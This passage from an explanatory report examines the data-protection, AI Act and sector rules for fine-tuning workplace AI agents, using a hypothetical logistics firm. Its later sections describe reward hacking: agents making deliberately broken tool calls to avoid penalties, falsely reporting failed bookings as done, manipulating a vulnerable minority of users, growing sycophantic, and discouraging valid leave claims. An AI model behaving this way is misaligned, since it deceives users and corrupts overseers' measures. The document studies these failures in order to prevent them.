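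An employee can ask for a copy of the personal data that Wexcombe holds about her. Microsoft offers customers only metadata for snapshots, on request through its support service, so Wexcombe would need its own list of the tickets it had used. All these terms come from the preview version of Copilot Tuning, which Microsoft is replacing, and customers will have to check the terms of the new version.

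### Reusing a support transcript

A customer writes to Wexcombe's support desk about a lost parcel, giving her address and mentioning that she will be in hospital on Thursday. Wexcombe collected these details to find the parcel, and under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle it may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose unless she consents or a specific law allows it. Article 6(4) lists what Wexcombe should consider when judging compatibility, including how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect her, and whether safeguards protect her. Training an agent to trace lost parcels is close to the original purpose, much closer than training one to identify customers who complain too often.

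Wexcombe also needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. It can process an employee's leave request because her employment contract requires it, but the contract is a poor basis for training a model because Wexcombe can grant leave without doing so. Legitimate interest is the most likely basis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, explained how it applies to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

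The company must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. This step is easy, since the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of such an interest.

The company must then show that it needs the personal data. The EDPB considers the processing unnecessary if a model that involves no personal data would achieve the purpose. This makes it harder for Wexcombe to justify using real tickets, because Microsoft's ThinkingBox researchers improved an office agent with records they wrote themselves. Wexcombe would have to show that records of invented employees left out something important, such as odd requests that nobody in HR would think to invent. It could test this by training one agent on each kind of data, but it would need a lawful basis for that experiment too.

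Finally, the company must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data, including how they could reasonably expect their data to be used. A line in a privacy policy is not enough to make a use reasonably expected. For models that adapt to what users tell them, the EDPB suggests asking whether the data changes only that person's service or the service for everyone. In live-use training, an employee who corrects the date of her leave expects her own record to change, but she may not know that the correction could alter the agent for 6,000 colleagues.

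If people's interests outweigh the company's, extra safeguards can help. The EDPB's examples include replacing real names with invented ones, waiting between collecting the data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out. The wait gives people who learn about the training time to object while their tickets are still easy to remove.

Legitimate interest does not cover the hospital visit. Health data comes under Article 9, which prohibits its use unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. One exception lets employers use health data to meet their duties under employment law. It covers keeping sick-leave records but would be hard to extend to training an agent on them. The EDPB also cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on data that a company collects in bulk and can't separate at the time. If such a set contains one sensitive item and no exception applies, the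 prohibition covers the whole set. Wexcombe therefore has a strong legal reason to sort its transcripts before it takes a snapshot.

The EDPB's opinion expressly does not analyse health and other sensitive data, the compatibility of purposes, impact assessments or automated decisions, all of which matter for an HR agent.

### When a tuned model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a company has an incentive to claim that its tuned weights contain no personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data. Five months later, the EDPB took a different view, saying that weights can retain information about people in mathematical form and that regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

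Under its test, the chance of extracting personal data about anyone in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant. The chance of obtaining such data through questions, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Both assessments must take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

A model designed to reply with personal data from its training can't pass, so an HR agent that had learned to reproduce leave balances from its weights would fail.

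The EDPB accepts that a regulator might reach different conclusions about an internal model and a public one, and might expect different levels of testing. This helps Wexcombe, since a driver with only a chat window can't run the more technical attacks. But colleagues know things that outsiders don't, and could recognise the Hull driver from her shift and contract alone. Regulators should consider this additional information, and also people who might get hold of the model without permission.

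Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks tried, and a test can miss training data, as Dai and colleagues' likelihood test did. If a regulator can't confirm from the company's documents that the company's measures were effective, the regulator can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even without extracting anyone's data from the model. For an agent trained on real HR cases, it would be safer to treat the weights as personal data and control them accordingly.

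### Erasure and unlawful training

Article 17 gives the Hull driver whose treatment appears in a manager's case note the right to have that information erased, but only in certain circumstances, for example if Wexcombe no longer needs the data, if it processed the data unlawfully, or if she objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. Wexcombe may refuse where it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. But a reason for keeping the original file doesn't automatically justify keeping a training copy. The company might have to keep an absence record in case of a tribunal claim and still have to remove it from the practice tasks.

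Whether her request also applies to the weights depends largely on the anonymity test. If the model is anonymous, she can demand erasure only from the tickets, the snapshot and any other copies. If it isn't, the dependable remedy is to retrain without her records. Regulators may not always insist on retraining. France's regulator, the CNIL, accepted in February 2025 that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request about a model. Wexcombe would find it hard to justify a refusal on those grounds if a new run took one night and cost a few thousand dollars.

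Regulators can also act without being asked. The EDPB says that if a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can impose fines, temporarily limit processing and order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that is proportionate. They can take into account that the company could retrain the model.

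In the EDPB's view, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later use if Wexcombe made the model anonymous before deploying it. Wexcombe could still face a penalty for the training itself.

The same reasoning applies to the base model a company starts from. If that model retains personal data, Wexcombe should check how the supplier trained it, including whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough where the risks are greater.

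### The EU's proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would have let companies rely on legitimate interest to train or operate AI, subject to conditions. Pseudonymised data would also have stopped being personal data for an organisation that had no means of identifying the people behind it. This second change would have helped Wexcombe little, because it can match almost any employee number to a name.

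Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that the member states' compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected Article 88c, the provision on AI and legitimate interest. The EDPB had already accepted that legitimate interest can support AI training under existing law, and removing the new article wouldn't change this, so the headline goes too far. The law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* describes a weaker version of the idea that survived in a recital, the explanatory text at the start of an EU law. Noerr regrets the deletion because it thinks companies need more certainty and finds consent barely workable in practice.

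Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also supported Article 88c, along with an exception for sensitive data that appears in AI training incidentally. That exception would have helped Wexcombe more, because legitimate interest can't justify training on a stray diagnosis in a transcript. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* is less favorable to Article 88c, arguing that the right to object is largely theoretical once a model has been trained on someone's data.

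The member states' position is not law, since the European Parliament must also agree to any amendment. A company planning a training run shouldn't count on an easier test than the one the EDPB described in 2024.

### Staff whose corrections train the agent

Employee consent is a weak legal basis for training because consent must be free, and someone who depends on an employer for her wages may not feel able to refuse. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB considers it unlikely that employees give consent freely, except where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. Employees can also withdraw consent at any time, and Wexcombe might then have to retrain the agent.

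The corrections could also be used to monitor the staff who make them. When an HR officer rewrites the agent's reply, the system may record her name, the time, the original and her version. Wexcombe needs the two texts to improve the agent, but with her name and the time it could also work out how many replies she handles in an hour and how often she departs from policy. An agreement rate like the one Liu reports for compliance officers is a useful check on the training data, but it becomes a performance score when broken down by person.

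Wexcombe can keep the two uses apart by removing names before the corrections enter the training set, limiting who can see the original logs, and banning the use of those logs in appraisals. In a team of five, colleagues may still recognise one another's writing. If a manager later wants to use the logs in a disciplinary case, the company needs a separate justification, because that is a new purpose.

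In Hamburg, Wexcombe would probably also need the agreement of its works council, which employees elect to represent them. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, a works council has a say in the introduction of technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to systems capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In January 2024 Hamburg's labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, partly because they used private accounts that the employer couldn't see. That reason wouldn't apply to an agent that logs every correction in Wexcombe's own tenant.

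A works agreement could settle which logs Wexcombe keeps, when it removes names and who may order a new training run. British law gives employees no comparable general right, so Wexcombe's staff in Hamburg might end up better protected than its staff in Hull, although corrections from both groups train the same weights.

### Whether leave administration is high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. In employment, these include systems for recruitment, for decisions on the terms of work, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to personal traits or behaviour, and for monitoring and evaluating workers. A system on this list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. Whether an HR agent is high-risk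 therefore depends on what Wexcombe uses it for.

| What the agent does | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the carry-over rule | Not high-risk | It gives information about a policy |
| Books leave when the balance and fixed rules allow it | Probably not high-risk | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Decides requests for unpaid leave case by case | Probably high-risk | It exercises judgement over the terms of work |
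| Flags drivers whose absences look suspicious | High-risk | It monitors and evaluates workers |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | It takes part in recruitment |

Training can unintentionally move an agent down this table. If Wexcombe adds managers' case notes to the practice tasks, the agent may start to judge which reasons for unpaid leave are good enough. Wexcombe could keep the agent's role administrative by setting written limits on what it may decide and using a tool that blocks discretionary requests from being filed without a manager's approval. Article 22 of the GDPR also supports requiring that approval, because it restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person.

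The duties for high-risk systems on this list start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as machinery or medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026. A system already in service when the duties start to apply to it generally has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act doesn't specify whether an annual tuning run would count as such a change.

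### High-risk systems that keep learning

Suppose Wexcombe lets the agent approve or refuse requests for unpaid leave. Under Article 15(4), the developer of a high-risk system that continues to learn in use must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. If the agent wrongly refuses part-time employees, the tickets will record those refusals, and the next training run may treat them as correct. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", and it is unclear whether a model retrained once a year would count, though the risk of bias exists either way.

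Before use, a high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, which is a documented check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

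Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the provider set them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Wexcombe might specify that it will retrain each spring on that year's leave tasks, leave the agent's tools unchanged, and deploy the new checkpoint only if its error rates for part-time and full-time staff differ by less than two percentage points. A run within those limits would need no new assessment, but adding disciplinary cases would require one. A plan to "improve continuously from user feedback" would probably be too vague to qualify, because it specifies neither the changes nor the resulting performance.

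These duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system, has lighter duties, including telling affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or makes another system high-risk by changing its purpose. If Wexcombe bought a general office assistant and tuned it to rank applicants, it would take on the provider's duties for that use. A company that builds its own HR agent and puts it into service under its own name may be the provider from the start.

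Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, it can use a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations as the threshold, or a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

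Wexcombe is nowhere near this. Reinforcement learning takes roughly eight operations per weight for each token the agent writes: two to generate the token and six to train on it. For a model with 27 billion weights and 30 million tokens, that is

8 × (2.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations

The lower limit is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, or 5,000 times as much. Wexcombe could therefore tune its agent every week for decades without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model. However, it could become the provider of a high-risk system if a single run changed the agent's purpose.

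### Medical software, banks and professional secrecy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the advance plan in Article 43(4). A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, it has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

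Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the software still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. The plan wouldn't allow the company to retrain the software to detect tumours. The FDA reviews such a plan in advance, but under the AI Act the provider of an employment system generally carries out its own conformity assessment. An employer could therefore set loose limits for itself, and a regulator might not read them until something had gone wrong.

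US banking rules changed twice in 2026. One change came on 17 April, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, a supervisory letter on the risks of relying on models that banks had followed for 15 years (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, Federal Reserve, 2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It recommends that banks document, justify and evaluate any adjustments they make to a supplier's model. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, although the recommendation would suit a tuned agent well.

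The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that the guidance left bankers to sort out agents for themselves. The agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use agents, according to a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks (OCC, 2026). By October, US regulators were asking banks how they limited, monitored and shut down their agents, according to people quoted in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

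The OCC then published *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November, a framework for its examiners named after the federal government's new term for AI in general. It creates no new requirements, and banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that examiners will focus more on what an agent can do and how easily the bank can reverse its actions than on how technically sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may also look for "scope drift", where a system's use spreads beyond its approved purpose, and for changes suppliers make to their models. The bank generally remains accountable even when a supplier develops or hosts the system.

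In the framework described in Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if updates change its behaviour. This is the most relevant point for weight training. The framework does not set a testing schedule, so a bank that updated its agent every night would have to justify its own schedule.

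Lawyers have stricter duties towards their clients. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advises them to get a client's informed consent before putting information about the client's case into a generative AI tool that learns from its inputs. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. The risk remains even if only one firm uses the tool, because the tool might reveal one client's information to a lawyer at the firm who is working for another client. A law firm that tuned a drafting agent on all its past cases could breach confidentiality without any data leaving its tenant.

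HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires a hospital to have a specific contract with any supplier that handles patient records on its behalf, and it limits many uses of those records to the minimum necessary. It does not cover employment records that a hospital holds as an employer. An agent trained on a hospital's HR records would therefore come under different rules from one trained on its patients' notes, and a nurse who was also a patient there could appear in both datasets.

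### Rules for finished products

Most of these rules work best when someone can identify a particular version of a model and who made it. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, published in Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that models that learn in use would undermine this. Regulators often use the computing power of the original training to decide which models need attention, but that would become a poor guide if models gained abilities while in use. He sees the same weakness in audits, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees a similar one in safety tests.

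He illustrates the problem of liability with an insurance example. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses it for months, unintentionally teaching it to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but may have had no way to notice it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model, and the software company is somewhere in between.

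Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This rule works reasonably well for Wexcombe's annual tuning, which has a date, a manager who ordered it and a checkpoint that others can examine. It works less well for live-use training, where thousands of small corrections add up to a change that nobody decided to make. Advance plans help with foreseen changes, but Wilf-Townsend is mainly concerned with unforeseen ones.

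The Commission's threshold for general-purpose models also supports his point about computing power. A run as small as the one that made Zhang and Mireshghallah's model reveal more private email addresses would use far less than the threshold of a third of the original training compute, but it could easily change whether the model passes the EDPB's anonymity test.

Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that his argument is speculative, and that continual learning in general-purpose models may never happen or may be harmless. If it does happen, he expects pressure to monitor the models continuously, possibly including each user's own version, and warns that such monitoring could threaten privacy. At Wexcombe, an outside monitor would have to read employees' conversations about sick leave to find out whether the agent had started treating them unfairly. The company would also need a lawful basis for that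 monitoring.

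## Whether the reward measures what the organisation wants

Wexcombe wants employees to get the leave they are entitled to, quickly and with correct records. No grader can score that directly in everyday use, so training has to increase something a computer can record, such as a closed request or a positive rating. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Scale's contract model did this when it added a sentence that its judge mistook for instructions. In a programming example from Jackson and colleagues, the reward includes a measure of code complexity, so an agent can learn to split the code into artificially small functions. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable regardless of how it earned the score.

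### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer, its coding agent, made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never received a negative reward.

Cursor hasn't published the scores, but simple numbers show how this can happen. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt then earns, on average,

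0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

Training makes honest attempts at this task less probable. Since the probabilities of everything the agent might do add up to 100%, other behaviour gains whatever honest attempts lose. The broken call never enters the data, so training does nothing to lower its probability, and its share grows even though nobody rewarded it. Discarding an attempt has the same effect here as giving it a score of 0, which is better than −0.6.

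If the chance of success is *p*, an honest attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which is negative only when *p* is below 50%. The agent would therefore keep making honest attempts at easy tasks and break its calls on hard ones. Comparing several attempts at the same task would weaken this effect, because honest attempts would then have an average advantage of 0 however hard the task was. But Composer attempts each request only once in live use.

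Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, an honest attempt that scores −0.6 is better, so training increases the share of honest attempts instead. Wexcombe could create the same loophole by discarding practice runs that crash or time out. For each tuning job on its platform, OpenAI reports the share of answers that the grader couldn't read. A few such errors are normal early in training, but a company should find out what score those answers receive and whether they become more common on hard tasks.

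The other loophole let Composer avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the programmer to clarify the request, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the behaviour, though it doesn't give the new formula.

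Cursor also gives its Tab feature a neutral score for doing nothing, which works well because nobody asked for the suggestion. But a programmer who asks for an edit and gets an unnecessary question loses time. Wexcombe could subtract a little from the reward whenever its agent asks for information already in the employee's record. The agent could still ask which week in March she meant without a deduction, but asking which depot she works at would lower its reward. If the deduction were too large, the agent would learn to guess instead of asking.

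### What real users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live-use training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, an agent that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no outside check on that score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report that Cursor can use to improve the training.

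This is convincing for errors that users notice quickly. If an edit breaks a program, the programmer will probably undo it or complain, and Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a system that recommends videos, also supports the argument. Training on users' own behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model, and the report argues that direct signals reduce the risk of reward hacking. However, it measures success by viewing, which is close to what the training rewarded, so the result doesn't show whether people were glad they had watched.

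Cursor's two cases support the argument less well. Programmers probably disliked the broken calls and needless questions, but Cursor's data excluded the broken calls, and its reward didn't penalise excessive questions. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. That is true, but in a reward hack the reward doesn't capture what users want.

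The argument fails when users can't see the error. An employee who asks for a week off sees the agent's reply but not the leave database. If the booking tool fails and the agent tells her the week is booked, she may thank it and discover the mistake only when her manager puts her on the rota. The argument also fails when users like a wrong answer. A driver who wants to carry over seven days of leave will be happier to hear "yes" than that the limit is five.

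### When approval is the reward

Microsoft's vacation-policy example for Copilot Tuning treats positive feedback as the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment with this kind of reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Meta model that had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The training produced much worse behaviour than a few wrong answers.

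In one of the four settings, users asked the agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the tool calls and tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had never tried to book, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The description is part of the model's input, so training can change the replies to one kind of person and leave the rest almost unchanged. At Wexcombe, 2% would be 120 employees, perhaps new starters who trust whatever HR tells them, and an agent that misled all 120 but nobody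 else would still be right 98% of the time.

General tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often didn't detect the change. The results held for other models with up to 27 billion weights. The main weakness is that language models played the users. The researchers also call one of the settings unrealistic, but they argue that the problem could arise even if only a small minority of real users gave such ratings.

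OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, but it didn't measure their effect separately from the other changes.

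An invented example shows how a new reward can weaken an old one. Suppose two possible replies to the driver who wants to carry over seven days get these scores:

| Reply | Main grader | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| "The limit is five days" | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "That should be fine" | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If approval has weight *w* and the main grader has weight 1 − *w*, the correct reply gets a reward of 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the pleasing one gets 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The pleasing reply gets the higher reward once *w* exceeds one third, even though the main grader still scores the correct reply higher.

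OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. User approval was therefore both part of the reward and part of the evidence for releasing the model. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later. It has since said it will block a launch over problems of this kind even when user tests look good.

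Meta ran a controlled comparison, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), using the heart that people can give to a reply from its chatbot. Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. It then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

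| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version that weighted hearts most heavily began to say goodbye repeatedly, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. An HR agent rewarded for closed tickets could pick up a similar habit.

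The reward model for hearts also sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because people rarely thank a chatbot for refusing. Filtering such examples out of the training data made little difference. These low scores matter for an HR agent, which often has to give correct but unwelcome answers. Hearts would also provide little data at a company of Wexcombe's size. Users gave them to about 0.1% of replies, so if Wexcombe's agent wrote 18,000 replies a week, it would get about 18 hearts.

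It is less clear how much sycophancy comes from approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model of training on preferences, that sycophancy increases when agreeable answers make up a larger share of the high-reward answers than of the starting model's answers overall. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of sycophancy by running three tests on each of three models whose developers publish a checkpoint from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after training on preferences. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

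The largest later rise in the study was 11.7 points, on a test of agreement with users' opinions. It came when the model OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could verify, so a company can't assume that an exact grader will prevent sycophancy. Another 2026 paper, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that a model can pick up sycophancy from the models that supply its preference data, even when the data seems neutral.

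Live ratings could still make the agent more sycophantic. The models that Yang and colleagues studied learned preferences from fixed sets of paired answers, so Han and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of what happens when a company adds its users' ratings to the reward. But Wexcombe should measure its agent's sycophancy both before and after tuning, because much of the sycophancy may already be in the model it buys.

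### When closing a request pays better than granting it

A company usually has more business measures than ratings. These measures are useful for managing staff, who know what they are for and can lose their jobs for cheating. Training an agent on the measures does not give it those restraints.

| Measure | What Wexcombe hopes it shows | How an agent could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|
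| Tickets closed | Employees got what they needed | Discourage valid claims |
| Handling time | The service is fast | Skip the balance lookup, or pass hard cases to a colleague |
| Manager approval | The decisions are sound | Steer people towards dates their manager prefers |
| Policy-check score | The agent follows the rules | Quote the right clause and apply it wrongly |

Suppose Wexcombe rewards its agent with 1 if a request closes within two days and 0 if it doesn't. A part-time driver asks to carry over four days, as she is entitled to. To process the claim, the agent has to check her contract, calculate her balance and ask her manager, who answers in time in 60% of such cases. The agent could instead reply that carry-over can be complicated for part-time staff, and ask whether she still wants to apply. Suppose 70 of every 100 employees who get that reply drop the claim, and another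 15 have theirs approved within two days.

The helpful reply then has an expected reward of 0.60 and the discouraging one has 0.85, so training would favour the discouraging reply. Yet if managers eventually approve every claim that employees pursue, the helpful reply gets all 100 employees their leave and the discouraging one gets it for only 30.

A grader that looks for false statements wouldn't catch this, because the reply contains none. Williams and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their booking experiment when they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The researchers thought this would be harder to detect than the lies.

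Wexcombe can avoid the problem in a training environment with invented employees, because HR knows what each of them is entitled to. The grader can give 0 to any attempt that ends without the four days recorded in the database, including one where the simulated employee gives up. For this to work, the simulated employee must be able to give up, unlike the cooperative users in ThinkingBox. In live use, nobody knows whether a withdrawn claim was valid until someone reviews it.

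Manager approval has a different flaw, because managers have interests of their own. A depot manager who is short of drivers in December may reject leave that the contract allows. If approval is the reward, the agent can learn to suggest January unprompted, or to leave an inconvenient fact out of the manager's summary.

### Rewarding what staff used to do

Suppose Wexcombe's old tickets include 60 valid carry-over requests from part-time employees, and staff wrongly refused 48 of them. If the grader gives 1 for matching the historical decision and 0 for anything else, these are the average rewards:

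| Agent's behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always grants the request | 0.20 |
| Refuses at random in 80% of cases, like the staff | 0.68 |
| Always refuses | 0.80 |

If nothing in the tickets distinguishes the 12 that staff granted from the ones they refused, an agent earns the most reward by refusing every time. Training can therefore make the agent more biased than the people it learned from.

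The habit could also be unlawful. The UK's Part-time Workers Regulations of 2000 prohibit treating part-time staff less favourably than comparable full-time staff without an objective justification. Removing the contract type from the tickets wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could infer it from the employee's weekly hours or shift pattern. A check against company policy helps only if the policy is lawful. If Wexcombe's handbook wrongly excluded part-time staff, an agent could get a perfect policy score by refusing them all.

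Once HR has written the right outcome for each practice task, it can test the agent with pairs of requests that differ only in the employee's contract. It can then check whether any difference in the answers has a lawful reason. This method detects only the biases that someone thinks to test for.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

Using several graders helps when each one covers something the others miss. Han and colleagues did this, but the version with the highest weight on hearts still said goodbye too often, because they optimised a weighted mix in which gains in hearts could make up for losses in helpfulness. They suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. For Wexcombe, the reward could be

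*R* = *c* × (0.8 + 0.2*a*)

where *c* is 1 if the records are correct and 0 if they aren't, and *a* is the employee's rating from 0 to 1. A pleasant wrong answer then earns 0, while a correct answer earns at least 0.8 even if the employee hates it. Han and colleagues left their version for future work, so they have no results for it.

OpenAI's fine-tuning platform plots each grader's score separately, which can reveal that a model is improving on one at the expense of another. But it keeps only the three checkpoints with the highest total reward on the validation tasks. If the grader is as flawed as Scale's first judge, these could be among the worst checkpoints.

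Delayed outcomes are harder to fake. An employee who thanked the agent for a false booking will know by March that it was false. OpenAI said in its first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to give Cursor less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result.

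But a payroll correction may arrive six weeks after a conversation, by which time the agent may have new weights, and it can be hard to tell which reply caused a late outcome. Han and colleagues' reward model predicted changes in the number of hearts with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot, but they warn that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model. Wexcombe could use late outcomes to check the reward instead of training on them. If payroll has to reverse high-scoring bookings as often as low-scoring ones, the reward isn't measuring whether bookings are correct.

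A company can also audit high-reward trajectories for anything more common in them than in the agent's attempts overall. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit prompted by its models' repeated mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained these words with other outputs for the same tasks. A reward designed to encourage a "nerdy" personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had first measured the habit in November 2025, when mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but it found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training. A subtle attempt to discourage someone is much harder to search for than an odd word.

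An organisation can audit a model before release by replaying real conversations with it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had unreleased OpenAI models write the next reply in conversations from earlier models. They report that auditing these replies would have found a new kind of reward hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. They estimated that GPT-5.4 would show this behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

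Random audits can easily miss manipulation that targets only a few users. If 2% of high-scoring conversations contain manipulation, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98<sup>50</sup>) of including none of them. A sample of 150 reduces that to about 5%. Wexcombe could do better by sampling withdrawn claims, new starters and part-time staff separately. Auditors should also read the tool logs, because the agent's stated reasons can mislead them. Williams and Carroll's models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

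Hidden checks, like those in ThinkingBox, stop the agent from reading the grader's requirements. But if the results count towards the reward, the agent can still find weaknesses in the checks by trial and error during training. A company therefore needs some checks that never affect the reward. Scale's second judge was such a check for the models trained with its first. These checks become less useful if staff keep adjusting the training until the agent passes, because staff are then fitting the agent to those checks too.

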